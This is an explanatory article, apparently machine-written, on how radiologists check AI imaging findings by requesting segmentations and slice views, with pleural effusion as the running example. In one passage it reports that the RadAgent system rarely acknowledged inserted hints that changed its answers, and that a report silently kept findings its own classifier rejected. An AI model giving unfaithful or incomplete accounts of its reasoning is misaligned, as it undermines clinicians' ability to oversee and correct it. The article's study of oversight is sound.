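# Clinician verification of AI imaging findings through on-demand segmentation and slice views

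## How radiologists read scans with AI assistance

Radiologists diagnose, and sometimes treat, disease using images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now analyses many of these images alongside them. Most of this software gives a result that the radiologist can accept or reject, but some newer systems also take requests. A radiologist who doubts a finding, meaning a statement that the scan shows a particular abnormality, can ask the system to outline the abnormality or show the part of the scan where it lies. An on-demand check is an outline, image or measurement that a clinician requests to test a finding.

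Most of what follows uses pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) as an example, because it is common and shows up on both chest X-rays and CT.

### From scan to signed report

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer calculates how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs them. The result is a volume, a three-dimensional grid of voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels. Each voxel holds a single number on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000, water is 0, muscle is around 50, and dense bone can exceed 1,000.

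Radiologists mostly read the volume as cross-sections, or slices, scrolling through several hundred of them for a typical chest scan. They can also recut the volume from front to back or from side to side. In a patient lying face up, an effusion looks like a grey crescent behind the lung that thickens and then thins as the reader scrolls. A single slice may leave it unclear whether a faint band is fluid, a thickened lining or a strip of collapsed lung, but the slices above and below often show which it is. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* that the relevant evidence in scans generally may be small or thinly scattered, and may depend on continuity from one slice to the next.

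The reader also keeps changing the display window. CT values span thousands of units, far more than the shades of grey an eye can separate on a monitor. The viewing software therefore spreads the greys over a limited range, with everything below it black and everything above it white. Two settings fix that range: the level *L*, which is its midpoint, and the width *W*. A voxel with value *v* gets the brightness

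(*v* − (*L* − *W*/2)) / *W*

with results below 0 shown as black and results above 1 as white. A common lung window has *L* = −600 and *W* = 1,500. In that window fluid at 10 units has a brightness of 0.91 and muscle at 50 units has 0.93, which look almost the same. A common soft-tissue window has *L* = 40 and *W* = 400, and there the two come out at about 0.43 and 0.53, so the fluid is visibly darker than the muscle beside it. A slice can contain an effusion and still not show it clearly if the window is wrong.

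While reading a scan, the radiologist takes measurements, compares it with earlier scans and dictates a report, which speech-recognition software transcribes. The report lists both positive findings (abnormalities that are present) and negative findings (abnormalities that are absent). For example, after reading "no pleural effusion", the doctor who ordered the scan will look for another cause of the patient's breathlessness. The radiologist corrects the text, adds a short conclusion and signs the report. The radiologist is then responsible for every statement in it, including any first suggested by another person or an AI tool.

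### Four kinds of imaging AI

Software can enter this process at several points, and what a radiologist has to check depends a good deal on which.

Worklist tools, or triage tools, change the order in which radiologists read scans. The software checks each new study for a few urgent conditions and moves suspicious studies up the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a Lunit tool that prioritises chest X-rays with pleural effusion, among other conditions, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Lunit's AI-based chest x-ray triage software* (2021). Reordering can speed up urgent reports. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a clinical deployment in which the mean time to a report for CT scans showing a clot in the lung's arteries fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Reordering doesn't shorten the queue, however, and the same review cites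 a simulation in which the longest waits could grow without safeguards.

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* describes detection tools as putting a heat map, marker or other sign on areas of the image that are probably abnormal. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, a recent example, detects and localises suspected abnormalities. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) covered its clearance in September. The radiologist still searches the image and writes the report, using the marks as a prompt.

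Report-drafting models take in the whole image and write the findings as text. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer (2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*) that radiologists would go from dictating the full report to reviewing and editing statements. A detection tool for one condition gives them one kind of claim to check, whereas a draft may cover dozens of structures and give a location, a severity and a comparison with the last scan for each. The Stanford radiologist Amy Hong, who has evaluated more than ten such models, has found them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. This gives radiologists a reason to ask where on the image a given sentence comes from.

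Agents are systems in which a language model decides which software tools to call and then works with the results. If asked about fluid in the chest, an agent might call one tool to outline the fluid and another to measure its volume before writing its answer. Ye and colleagues write that an agent, at a minimum, keeps track of its task, plans steps, calls tools, observes the results and decides when to answer or hand over to a human. Their examples include RadAgent, which interprets chest CT step by step. An agent that can call an outlining tool to prepare an answer can also call it when a radiologist asks, if its designers allow it.

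### What is in routine use

Detection and triage tools are now common products. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 76% of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Authorisation is a poor guide to use because hospitals don't have to buy authorised devices.

The best count of actual AI use comes from the United Kingdom, where every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of departments used AI in some form. It helped with image interpretation in 58% of them, with acquiring images in 41% and with prioritising scans in 26%. Only 11% used it for drafting reports, and the census had no category for agents. It counts drafting as an administrative task, so the 11% probably includes software that tidies up a radiologist's own words as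 well as models that write from the image.

Although AI is widely used, most departments that used it for interpretation saw no change in workload, while 15% reported an increase and 13% a reduction. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that the software may give radiologists more information to consider on each scan. One radiologist complained that AI slowed down stroke reporting because its output had to be checked, was often wrong, and then had to be explained in the report. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the American neuroradiology (brain and spine imaging) departments surveyed used AI, mainly for stroke. Smaller numbers used it to generate reports or outline structures. Respondents there also saw little effect on workload.

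Some models that draft a report from the image are approved products, while others are still experimental. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that one institution used such a model in its live workflow for all plain X-rays from November 2023 to April 2024. Palmer reported in June 2026 that the US FDA had authorised none of these tools and that US practices used them only within approved research studies. Two had received "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with the agency and a faster review but no permission to sell. A third company received the same status in November, and its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), still described the device as investigational. South Korea's regulator, by contrast, approved a drafting tool for chest X-rays in June, according to Kim's *DEEPNOID Inc.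 Receives Product Approval* (2026). The drafting tools nearest to the market are mostly for chest X-rays, which are single flat images with no slices to call up. Cognita and its competitor Aidoc are working on CT versions.

AI agents could answer a radiologist's request to see the evidence for a finding more readily than other AI systems, but they remain research systems and have had the least clinical testing. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, calls the clinical evidence for agents "almost nonexistent". Fewer than ten studies met the inclusion criteria of the systematic reviews it draws on, and none showed a benefit to patients in a prospective multicentre trial.

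### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a detection tool reads 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a pleural effusion, and answers yes or no for each.

- A true positive is a real effusion that the tool reports.
- A false negative is a real effusion that the tool misses.
- A false positive is a report of fluid in a chest that has none.
- A true negative is a correct "no effusion".

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool detects, and specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears. If 100 of 10,000 chest scans show an effusion and the tool reports 95 of them, its sensitivity is 95%. If it clears 9,405 of the 9,900 scans without an effusion, its specificity is also 95%.

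Those are respectable figures, close to the ones Lunit gives for its triage software, but 495 of the tool's 590 alarms are false. A radiologist who accepted every alarm would be wrong about five times in six. This happens because the condition is rare. As Knowable Magazine explains, a test given to large numbers of people without a disease has many more chances to raise a false alarm. In a ward where half the patients had effusions, 95% of the same tool's alarms would be correct.

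Human readers produce the same four kinds of result, and how many of each depends on two separate factors. Discrimination is how well the reader can tell chests with fluid from chests without it, and the threshold is how readily the reader reports fluid. Someone who reports an effusion at the slightest blurring of the lung's lower edge will catch more effusions and raise more false alarms, without being any better at telling chests with fluid from those without.

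Outlines need a different measure. A segmentation, or mask, marks every pixel or voxel that a model assigns to a structure or abnormality; for an effusion, that is every voxel the model takes to be fluid. The usual way to score a mask is to compare it with one that an expert has drawn. The Dice score does this by measuring their overlap:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both masks) / (voxels in the first + voxels in the second)

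The Dice score runs from 0, for no overlap between two masks, to 1, for identical masks. If a radiologist marks 1,000 voxels as effusion, the model marks 800, and 720 voxels are in both masks, the score is (2 × 720)/(1,000 + 800), or 0.8.

Researchers test how a tool affects its users with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases under different conditions and are scored against a reference standard. For example, twenty radiologists might read the same 200 chest scans for effusion with and without AI marks, with an expert panel's verdict as the answer key. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study in which 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, 60 of which contained a cancerous nodule, a far higher share than an ordinary clinic would see. Researchers often enrich their cases like this because they would otherwise need thousands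 of images to collect enough disease, but it may also make readers more alert than they would be in routine practice.

### Relying on the answer

Radiologists can rely on an AI result too much or too little. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong. For example, the tool reports an effusion, and the radiologist signs off on it even though the grey band on the scan is thickened lining, not fluid. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when a radiologist tired of false alarms dismisses a small effusion that the tool correctly reported. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude, so a doctor may distrust a tool and still follow it at the end of a long shift.

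Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching and judging for oneself. It can occur both when the software flags a finding and when it flags nothing. If the software has marked nothing at the base of the lung, for example, the reader may look there less carefully and report "no pleural effusion" when the tool has missed one. Knowable Magazine calls this second pattern automation complacency.

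Ideally, a radiologist accepts an AI tool's answer whenever it is right and rejects it whenever it is wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests monitoring how often radiologists agree with their software. If they accept 99 results out of 100 from a tool that is 95% accurate, she says, someone should talk to them. About five of a typical hundred results would be wrong, so they would have accepted at least four wrong ones. Agreement rates alone don't show which of the accepted results are wrong.

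Catching an AI system's errors in an individual case requires someone to look at that case, and on-demand segmentation seems well suited to this. A radiologist who doubts a reported "small left pleural effusion" can ask for the outline, scroll through the slices and decide whether the finding is right. This looks much like oversight, if oversight means that a person can catch the system's errors and correct them. But being able to ask the system to show what it found may not be enough for a clinician to oversee it.

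## How a clinician's request for a segmentation or slice view works

The clearest proposal for such a request comes from the April 2026 paper on RadAgent, the chest CT agent mentioned earlier. It describes a possible use in which a radiologist reads a report written by RadAgent, then asks for a segmentation of a pleural effusion on the CT volume to check whether the reported fluid is there. The paper's experiments did not test this use. They scored the text of the reports, and no clinician made a request. RadAgent does have the tools such a request would need, so it is possible to trace how one would work, from the question to the image.

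### How RadAgent writes a report

RadAgent is a language model with access to ten tools. Two answer questions in words, one about the whole CT volume and one about single slices. A third drafts a complete report, and a fourth estimates the probability of each of 18 chest abnormalities. Two produce segmentation masks, one for organs and other normal anatomy and one for fluid around the lungs or heart. Three select slices, and the last sets the display window.

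The process starts with a draft from CT-Chat, an earlier model that writes a report from the whole scan in one step. RadAgent then works through a nine-item checklist, which an AI model drafted and a radiologist corrected. The item on the pleura (the lining around the lungs) covers effusion, thickening and air outside the lung. At each turn, the language model either calls another tool or finishes. With each call, it also writes an updated list of the findings so far. If two tools give contradictory results, the model is instructed to call more tools and go with the majority. The final report summarises the last version of the list. The trace, the stored record of the run, contains every tool call with its input and output.

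The developers compared RadAgent's reports with CT-Chat's using F1, which is the Dice score applied to lists of abnormalities instead of voxels. F1 is twice the number of abnormalities that appear in both the AI report and the reference, divided by the total number in the two. When each type of abnormality counts equally, RadAgent scored 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat, a relative gain of 35.4%, which implies a rise from about 16 to 22 out of 100. With all abnormalities pooled, it scored 5.1 points higher, a relative gain of 18.6%, which implies a rise from about 27 to 33. RadAgent starts with CT-Chat's draft, so the improvement comes from how it revises that draft.

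The pooled score of 33 is a real improvement from a low base. It means that if an AI report named as many abnormalities as the reference did, only about a third of them would match, so a radiologist working with such reports would have a lot to check.

RadAgent learned when to use its tools through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. The score combined report quality with several measures of tool use, including whether calls ran successfully, how many different tools the model tried and whether it followed the checklist. None of these measured whether a person could verify the result. After training, a typical run consisted of the draft, the abnormality classifier and then repeated questions to CT-Chat about the whole scan. So although RadAgent can segment an effusion, it will often report one, or rule one out, without doing so.

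### Following a request for an effusion

Suppose the report says "left pleural effusion" and the radiologist asks to see it.

The language model has to turn the request into a call to the effusion tool. The tool receives only the CT volume, not the report's sentence or the side of the chest, so it processes the scan the same way whatever the report says. It returns two masks, one for fluid around the lungs and one for fluid around the heart. Fluid on the left and right has the same label, so the radiologist has to look at where the mask lies to check the word "left".

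The tool's segmentation model comes from University Hospital Basel's *TotalSegmentator*, a free software package that outlines more than 100 structures on CT. Its developers trained the effusion model on small datasets separate from the package's main collection, and they warn users to expect it to work "less robustly". They also state that the package is not a medical device and is not for clinical use.

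The next step is to choose a slice, since the mask of a large effusion can span dozens of them. One of RadAgent's tools counts the marked voxels in each horizontal slice and returns the slice with the most. If the mask has several disconnected parts, as it would with fluid on both sides, the tool returns one slice for each part. A second tool returns several slices spread roughly evenly through each part, three unless the agent specifies another number.

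Either choice leaves out most of the mask. Suppose the mask contains 400,000 voxels over 80 slices, and the fullest slice has 9,000 of them. A radiologist who sees only that slice sees a little over 2% of the mask, and any three slices show less than 7%. The fullest slice is also likely to be the easiest to judge, so a good response to the request would let the radiologist scroll through the entire mask, including its thin edges.

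This kind of slice selection also fails when there is no mask. If the report says "no pleural effusion" and the effusion tool marks nothing, there is no slice with the largest marked area to return. RadAgent's third slice tool can still take evenly spaced slices from the whole scan, five by default. In one published trace, where the agent was looking for catheters and other devices, these were slices 49, 99, 149, 198 and 248. A radiologist can't confirm a negative finding from five such slices. If the slices in the scan are 1.5 millimetres apart, the selected ones are about 75 millimetres apart, and a shallow effusion at the base of the lung could fit between two of them.

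The windowing tool then sets the greys. RadAgent's preset for the mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs, has a level of 50 and a width of 350. It keeps the values from

50 − 350/2 = −125 to 50 + 350/2 = 225

Hounsfield units. Fluid at 10 units gets a brightness of (10 + 125)/350, or 0.39, and muscle at 50 units gets 0.50.

If no window is set, RadAgent's tool for questions about slices spreads the grey scale across the slice's full range of values. In a slice that ranges from air at −1,000 HU to bone at 1,000 HU, fluid and muscle would then differ by 2% of the grey scale, compared with 11% in the mediastinal window. A radiologist who used such a slice to check a finding might reject a real effusion.

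### Adding a volume

A mask also gives a volume, which is the number of marked voxels multiplied by the size of each. If voxels measure 0.7 by 0.7 millimetres within a slice and slices are 1.5 millimetres apart, each voxel occupies 0.735 cubic millimetres. For the mask in the example,

400,000 × 0.735 = 294,000 cubic millimetres

or 294 millilitres, since a millilitre is 1,000 cubic millimetres. TotalSegmentator can output this figure, although RadAgent has no measuring tool of its own. It would add something to most reports, because radiologists usually describe the size of an effusion only in words. Outlining one by hand takes too long.

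The example's volume of 294 millilitres is more precise than the method can support. TotalSegmentator's effusion model originated in *Automated Detection, Segmentation, and Classification of Pleural Effusion From Computed Tomography Scans* (Sexauer, Yang and colleagues, 2022). On test scans from the researchers' own hospital, the model's volume differed from the manual one by an average of 33 millilitres and a median of 13. On 34 scans from a public collection, the average difference was 87 millilitres. An 87-millilitre error would put the true volume in the example at 207 or 381 millilitres.

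Later work has reduced the error. In *AI-Assisted Pleural Effusion Volume Estimation from Contrast-Enhanced CT Images*, Basu, Fröding and colleagues (2025) reported an average difference of 6.5 millilitres on 77 scans from the same public collection. Their comparison model, which was the same type as Sexauer and colleagues' but trained on different scans, was off by 23 millilitres. Basu and colleagues also found only moderate agreement among three radiologists on 16 of the public scans, so manual outlines are an uncertain standard too.

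The radiologist needs to see the outline as well as the volume, because the volume can be correct even when the outline is wrong. If a mask misses 30 millilitres of fluid at one edge and includes 30 millilitres of collapsed lung at another, the total is still exactly right. The model that was off by only 6.5 millilitres had an average Dice score of 0.82, so its masks still differed visibly from the manual ones.

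### Other systems that could answer a request

RadAgent's effusion example is favourable because fluid around the lungs and fluid around the heart are the only abnormalities its segmentation tools can outline. The tools can also outline normal anatomy, so a radiologist who doubted a reported lung nodule could get an outline of the lobe around it but not of the nodule.

*CT-Navigator* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for whole-body CT scans that relies less on masks. The agent starts from a single composite image of 64 evenly spaced slices and has six tools. Three let the language model view particular slices at higher resolution, choose a window, and magnify a region, which returns an enlarged crop and the original slice with a box around the area. A segmentation tool outlines anatomy, a measurement tool gives the size and density of organs and the size of lung nodules, and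 a retrieval tool finds three captioned example images that resemble a description.

RadAgent's main slice tools depend on a mask, so a segmentation error can lead a clinician checking a finding to the wrong slice. In CT-Navigator, the language model chooses the slice number after looking at the overview. It can therefore show a finding that no segmentation tool covers, but it may pick a slice that misses the abnormality if it has misread the overview.

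CT-Navigator answered 79.5% of 7,000 test questions correctly, compared with 61.9% for the best competing model, GPT-5.6-Sol. The test questions came from radiology reports at one medical institution, which also supplied CT-Navigator's training questions, though from different patients. This shared source probably accounts for some of the lead. On three outside test sets, CT-Navigator beat the best competitor by 3.5 to 7.4 points, excluding one model that had trained on one of those sets. It was weakest on open-ended questions about counts and sizes, answering 42.4% correctly even though it could call a measurement tool. These scores measure only the agent's accuracy, not whether the slices it viewed would help a radiologist catch a wrong answer.

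Other models can outline a wider range of findings from a written request. *VoxTell* (2025) takes free text, including phrases from radiology reports, and returns a 3D mask. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HoloCT, a single model that writes the findings and draws the masks. In principle, a radiologist could click any sentence in a report to send it to such a model as the request.

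A model that accepts any wording needs a way to reject requests, because a radiologist testing a finding may ask for something that isn't there. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synergistic Vision-Language Reinforcement Enables Scalable On-Demand Analysis across Diverse Clinical Tasks*. Their model, SyRe, separated valid from invalid requests almost perfectly, but they describe the invalid ones as semantically incorrect or nonsensical. A request to outline an effusion in a chest that has only a thickened lining makes sense, so it is likely to be harder to reject.

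Wang and colleagues also let doctors correct SyRe's masks. In one liver cancer case, a clinician's changes raised the Dice score from 0.775 to 0.974. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) describes a system that updates a mask only after a person approves the change. Such corrections are meant to improve the outline of a finding that everyone agrees is present. Correcting the outline doesn't settle whether the finding is present, which is what a clinician making an on-demand check wants to know.

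### Tool calls, traces and new requests

An agent can call a segmentation tool, a clinician can read about that call later, or a clinician can ask for a new segmentation. All three can involve the same software and the same image, but they give the clinician quite different things. People who describe agents as "verifiable" don't always say which of the three they mean.

The agent makes its own tool calls before anyone reads the report. Each result becomes input for the language model's next step. CT-Navigator called its segmentation tool on 14% of the test questions about counts and sizes, and less often on other kinds of questions. These calls may make the answer more accurate, but they involve no human check.

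A clinician who reads the trace afterwards can see what the agent did. In one of RadAgent's published traces, the CT-Chat draft mentions nodules a few millimetres wide in both lungs. The classifier then gives a lung nodule a probability of 0.43 and labels it negative, yet the final report keeps the nodules. The report doesn't mention this disagreement, so the trace would be useful to a radiologist. But the trace consists mostly of text from other models, and it can't show a mask that the agent never made. It also doesn't fully explain why the agent answered as it did. When the developers inserted hints into the instructions and RadAgent changed its answer to match, it acknowledged the hint only 37% of the time.

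A new request produces evidence that may not have existed when the agent wrote the report. If RadAgent reported an effusion based on CT-Chat's answers and the radiologist then asks for a mask, the mask can help test whether there is an effusion, but it can't explain why RadAgent reported one. Whether the effusion is there is usually the more important question for the radiologist who has to sign the report.

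*CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working version of such requests, a chest X-ray agent that handles what the paper calls visual evidence requests. Its language model interprets the user's request without access to the X-ray, then calls software that measures the image using fixed rules for 12 diagnostic tasks. In one example, a user asks for the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and the agent answers that it is 0.42, which is normal. When the user asks to see the measurement, the agent returns the X-ray with the heart's width marked in red and the lungs' width in blue. For the same X-ray, MedGemma, a medical model without these tools, gave a ratio of about 0.6, which would mean an enlarged heart, and responded that it couldn't mark the image.

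A radiologist could judge those two lines in seconds. But Lee and colleagues tested the agent on 1,946 dialogues generated by another language model, and then with a simulated user, not with clinicians. The correct answers came from the same measuring software the agent uses. They chose this to test whether the agent fetches the right evidence and reports it accurately, and a manual review had supported the software's measurements in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. However, an agent that passed on a line the software had misplaced would still score as correct.

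*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of interactive segmentation, points out that simulated users also leave out the time a person spends searching, scrolling and adjusting the window. They can't show whether a person recovers from a misleading output, which is the main thing to know about a check. The review recommends studies in which clinicians receive some deliberately imperfect suggestions.

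A system can also show a radiologist evidence without being asked. *Radiologist Copilot* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for liver CT that attaches three slices to every report, taken from the middle of the largest lesion or, if it finds none, the middle of the liver. The radiologist doesn't have to remember to request them, but the system chooses which part of the scan they show.

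### The argument for oversight

The claim that on-demand checks give clinicians real oversight of an AI system depends on six premises, and the RadAgent experiments don't test any of them with clinicians.

1. The output differs between real and false findings. If the effusion tool draws a similar crescent around fluid and around a thickened lining, the radiologist learns little from seeing one. The difference also has to be visible in the slices and window that the system returns.

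2. The tool does not share the error it checks. A segmentation model can be accurate on most scans and still fail on the ones that matter here, namely those where the report is wrong. Collapsed lung that looks like fluid to the report-writing model might look like fluid to the segmentation model as well.

3. Asking keeps the clinician's own judgement active. The hope is that a radiologist who has to decide what to doubt and what to request will go on thinking about the scan, where one who receives a finished answer might not. But someone could also request an outline out of habit, glance at it and move on.

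4. Seeing the output improves discrimination, not just acceptance. A radiologist who accepts more findings after seeing outlines will accept more of the correct ones, which looks like progress if nobody counts the false ones. The outlines help only if they make the radiologist better at telling the two apart.

5. Clinicians make requests where the errors are. They will presumably ask about findings that strike them as doubtful. A confident, plausible mistake may never prompt a request, and neither may an effusion that the report doesn't mention.

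6. The clinician can act on the result. A radiologist with time to spare and the authority to change the report can delete a false effusion or order an ultrasound scan to settle the matter. It is less clear what a junior doctor can do at night with an AI draft, a suspicious outline and nobody to ask.

One weak premise can undo the strength of the others. In an invented example, 100 reports falsely describe an effusion, and radiologists request an outline for 40 of them. The outline is missing or plainly wrong in 30 of those cases, the radiologist notices in 24, and 22 reports get corrected. If the segmentation tool were perfect, so that all 40 outlines revealed the error, only about 29 reports would be corrected. Doubling the number of requests with the original tool would raise the total to 44. In the other ten of the original 40 cases, the radiologist saw a convincing outline of fluid that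 wasn't there and may now be surer of the false finding than before.

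## What a segmentation shows about a finding, and what it does not

The first premise requires the output of an on-demand check to differ between real and false findings. Whether it does depends on what the radiologist wants to know. Suppose a report mentions a left pleural effusion, and the system outlines a crescent behind the left lung. That outline can be good evidence that something abnormal is there, weak evidence that it is an effusion, and no evidence about whether the AI system reported an effusion because of that crescent.

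*Beyond Masks* (2026) points out that a mask encodes only the extent of a structure, whereas a radiology report also covers attributes such as a smooth or ragged margin, relationships such as contact with the pleura, absences, and changes since the last scan. The mask also omits the model's uncertainty. HoloCT, the model from Xie and colleagues that both writes findings and draws masks, calculates a probability for each voxel and marks those above 0.5, so a voxel at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99. Most of the evidence is therefore in the scan itself, and the outline is useful mainly for directing the radiologist to the right place.

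### Checking an answer and explaining it

People use "explanation" to mean both evidence that an answer is right and an account of how a system reached it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow the line to check that it crosses no walls, without searching the rest of the maze or knowing how the system found the route.

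Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation produced such a gain too. This evidence is suggestive at best for radiology, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, and only one of the tasks (treating sepsis) was medical.

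An outline of an effusion can be checked much like the route through the maze. The radiologist can see whether the voxels inside it have the density of fluid and follow the crescent from slice to slice. This requires knowing what fluid looks like, just as checking the route requires knowing that walls can't be crossed.

A good outline can also come close to confirming a finding, but a bad one doesn't rule it out. As Fok and Weld note, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other route. Likewise, if the tool outlines a rib instead of an effusion, the tool has failed, but there may still be an effusion two slices lower. The radiologist therefore has to search the scan before deleting the finding.

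### From effusions to diffuse disease

Pleural effusion is close to the ideal case for segmentation because free fluid collects in a predictable place and has a predictable density. The dedicated model from Sexauer and colleagues detected an effusion in all 48 patients who had one and raised one false alarm among 48 who did not. The test did not include patients whose reports falsely described an effusion, who would probably be harder to classify.

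Even here, the outline leaves part of the diagnosis open. One of the example scans shows an ordinary effusion on the left and an empyema, a collection of pus, on the right. Both lie between the lung and the chest wall, and their outlines could look much the same. When shape doesn't distinguish two fluids, density can help. *Automated Detection, Segmentation, and Classification of Pericardial Effusions on Chest CT* describes a model that outlines fluid around the heart. Its developers used each mask to decide where to measure density, took the median Hounsfield value inside it, and separated blood from other fluid with a cut-off of 24.5 units. Given one patient with blood around the heart and one with other fluid, the one with blood would have the higher density about 94% of the time.

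Collapsed and infected lung are harder to tell apart. CT shows a dense grey area when part of a lung loses its air, either because the lung has collapsed or because pneumonia has filled its air spaces with fluid and inflammatory cells. A perfect outline would follow the same edge in both cases. Distinguishing them depends mostly on other clues. Collapse shrinks the lobe and pulls neighbouring structures towards it, and collapsed tissue usually brightens more after a contrast injection. The patient's temperature and blood tests also matter. A radiologist who requests an outline to check "pneumonia" will see a convincing picture of the dense area and could easily mistake agreement about the area for agreement about the diagnosis.

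A suspected clot in a lung artery raises a different difficulty because it may be an artefact of the scan. Contrast in the blood makes the arteries look bright, and a clot shows up as a dark gap, but breathing during the scan or uneven mixing of the contrast can also leave dark gaps. A model may outline the gap accurately whether or not it is a clot, so the radiologist needs the slices more than the mask. A clot usually keeps a definite edge across neighbouring slices and in other planes, whereas movement tends to blur everything at that level. If the gap is only a few voxels wide, a coloured overlay may cover that edge.

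Diffuse disease may have no clear border to draw. Xie and colleagues tested HoloCT on free-text descriptions of chest findings, from single nodules to hazy patches across both lungs. Its masks had an average Dice score of 0.291 overall and 0.252 for diffuse findings. *VoxTell*'s model scored 0.259 overall and 0.149 for diffuse findings, even though its training data overlapped with the test scans.

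If two masks contain 1,000 voxels each, a Dice score of 0.291 means they share 291 voxels. The average could come from uniformly mediocre masks or from a mix of some excellent ones and many complete misses, and a radiologist looking at a single mask can't tell which kind it is. Researchers often count a much lower overlap as a success. Subramanian, Yu and colleagues (2026) count a Dice score of 0.05 or higher as a "hit" in *Open-Ended CT Volume Segmentation with Weak Supervision from Language*. Two masks of equal size reach that threshold by sharing one voxel in twenty.

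A low score is also hard to interpret when the disease fades gradually into normal lung, because even two radiologists would draw different borders. The haze may be real even if the outline is poor, so a poor mask is weak evidence against the report for findings like these.

HoloCT can also read a chest scan unprompted, write its own findings and outline each one. Its F1 score for detecting findings in this mode was 0.278, compared with 0.239 for a pipeline of two separate models. If HoloCT's list and the reference list were equally long, about 28 of every 100 findings it wrote would match the reference. The other 72 would also have masks, because HoloCT draws one for every finding it reports, so a radiologist can't treat the existence of a mask as a sign that the finding is real.

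### Why a gain for the model is not a gain for the reader

Asking for masks makes HoloCT more accurate. Xie and colleagues had it screen scans for 18 types of lesion, once with a request for masks and once with only the question. The mean F1 score was 0.562 with the request and 0.505 without it. For a smaller version of the model, the scores were 0.531 with the request and 0.504 without it. This is probably because drawing a mask makes the language model use fine spatial detail. When the researchers blocked its access to that detail in a separate screening test, the benefit of requesting a mask shrank from 1.47 to 0.53 percentage points.

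HoloCT's answer improves when it produces a mask, whether or not anyone looks at the mask, so a hospital could get the same improvement by requesting masks for every scan and hiding them. Seeing the mask would help radiologists if those who saw it judged more findings correctly than those who saw the same answer without it. Xie and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they call for trials that do.

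The experiment also raises a problem for on-demand checks. If asking for a mask can change HoloCT's answer, a radiologist who asks for one after reading the report may see evidence for a slightly different answer from the one reported. The system would need to tell the radiologist when the two answers differ.

HoloCT's reader study compared the model with radiologists working separately. On 166 scans checked for colon lesions, where HoloCT gave text but no masks, it was right on 147 and the most accurate senior radiologist on 138. On 141 scans checked for thyroid tumours, HoloCT was right on 115 and the most accurate senior radiologist on 110. HoloCT was right on 11 thyroid scans that that radiologist got wrong, and wrong on six that the radiologist got right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 121. The study doesn't show how much closer to 121 a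 mask could bring a clinician, because nobody in it had to choose between the two answers.

There is some evidence that even a correct mask can lead to wrong answers, though it comes from AI models rather than clinicians. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, built a set of 2,494 questions about medical images, each with a correct mask of the relevant region. When given the mask, models corrected some wrong answers but also abandoned some right ones. The results also depended on how the researchers drew the mask. In one ultrasound example, a model answered wrongly when given a box around the lesion and correctly when given an outline, which showed the lesion's shape.

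Their own system compares the answers with and without the mask before choosing one. On another question set, it changed 7.5% of answers from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong, the best result among the methods that used masks. Radiologists may be less suggestible than these models, or suggestible in other ways. But the result is a reason to count both the wrong answers that people correct after seeing a mask and the right answers they abandon.

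### Asking for something that is not there

When a radiologist types "outline the pleural effusion," the request is worded as if there is one. If there isn't, the correct output is an empty mask. The wording of the request can't bias RadAgent's effusion tool, which receives only the scan. Models that accept free text cover far more findings, but many have trouble returning an empty mask.

*R²-Seg* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme results. The study used BiomedParse, a widely used text-driven model, to outline five types of tumour on MRI slices, half of which contained no tumour. This was a severe test because the tumour types were unfamiliar to the model. BiomedParse marked something on every tumour-free slice for four of the types and on 97% of them for the fifth. It often outlined the entire organ.

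Shen and colleagues then added a filter, R²-Seg, that discards any marked area that is too small, too uncertain, or too similar to normal tissue. The table gives the share of slices on which each method marked a tumour, calculated from their sensitivity and specificity figures.

| Tumour | BiomedParse, tumour present | BiomedParse, tumour absent | R²-Seg, tumour present | R²-Seg, tumour absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
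| Bladder | 100% | 100% | 34% | 46% |
| Uterus | 100% | 100% | 42% | 40% |
| Prostate | 100% | 100% | 65% | 41% |
| Breast | 99.8% | 97% | 41% | 27% |
| Cervix | 100% | 100% | 30% | 37% |

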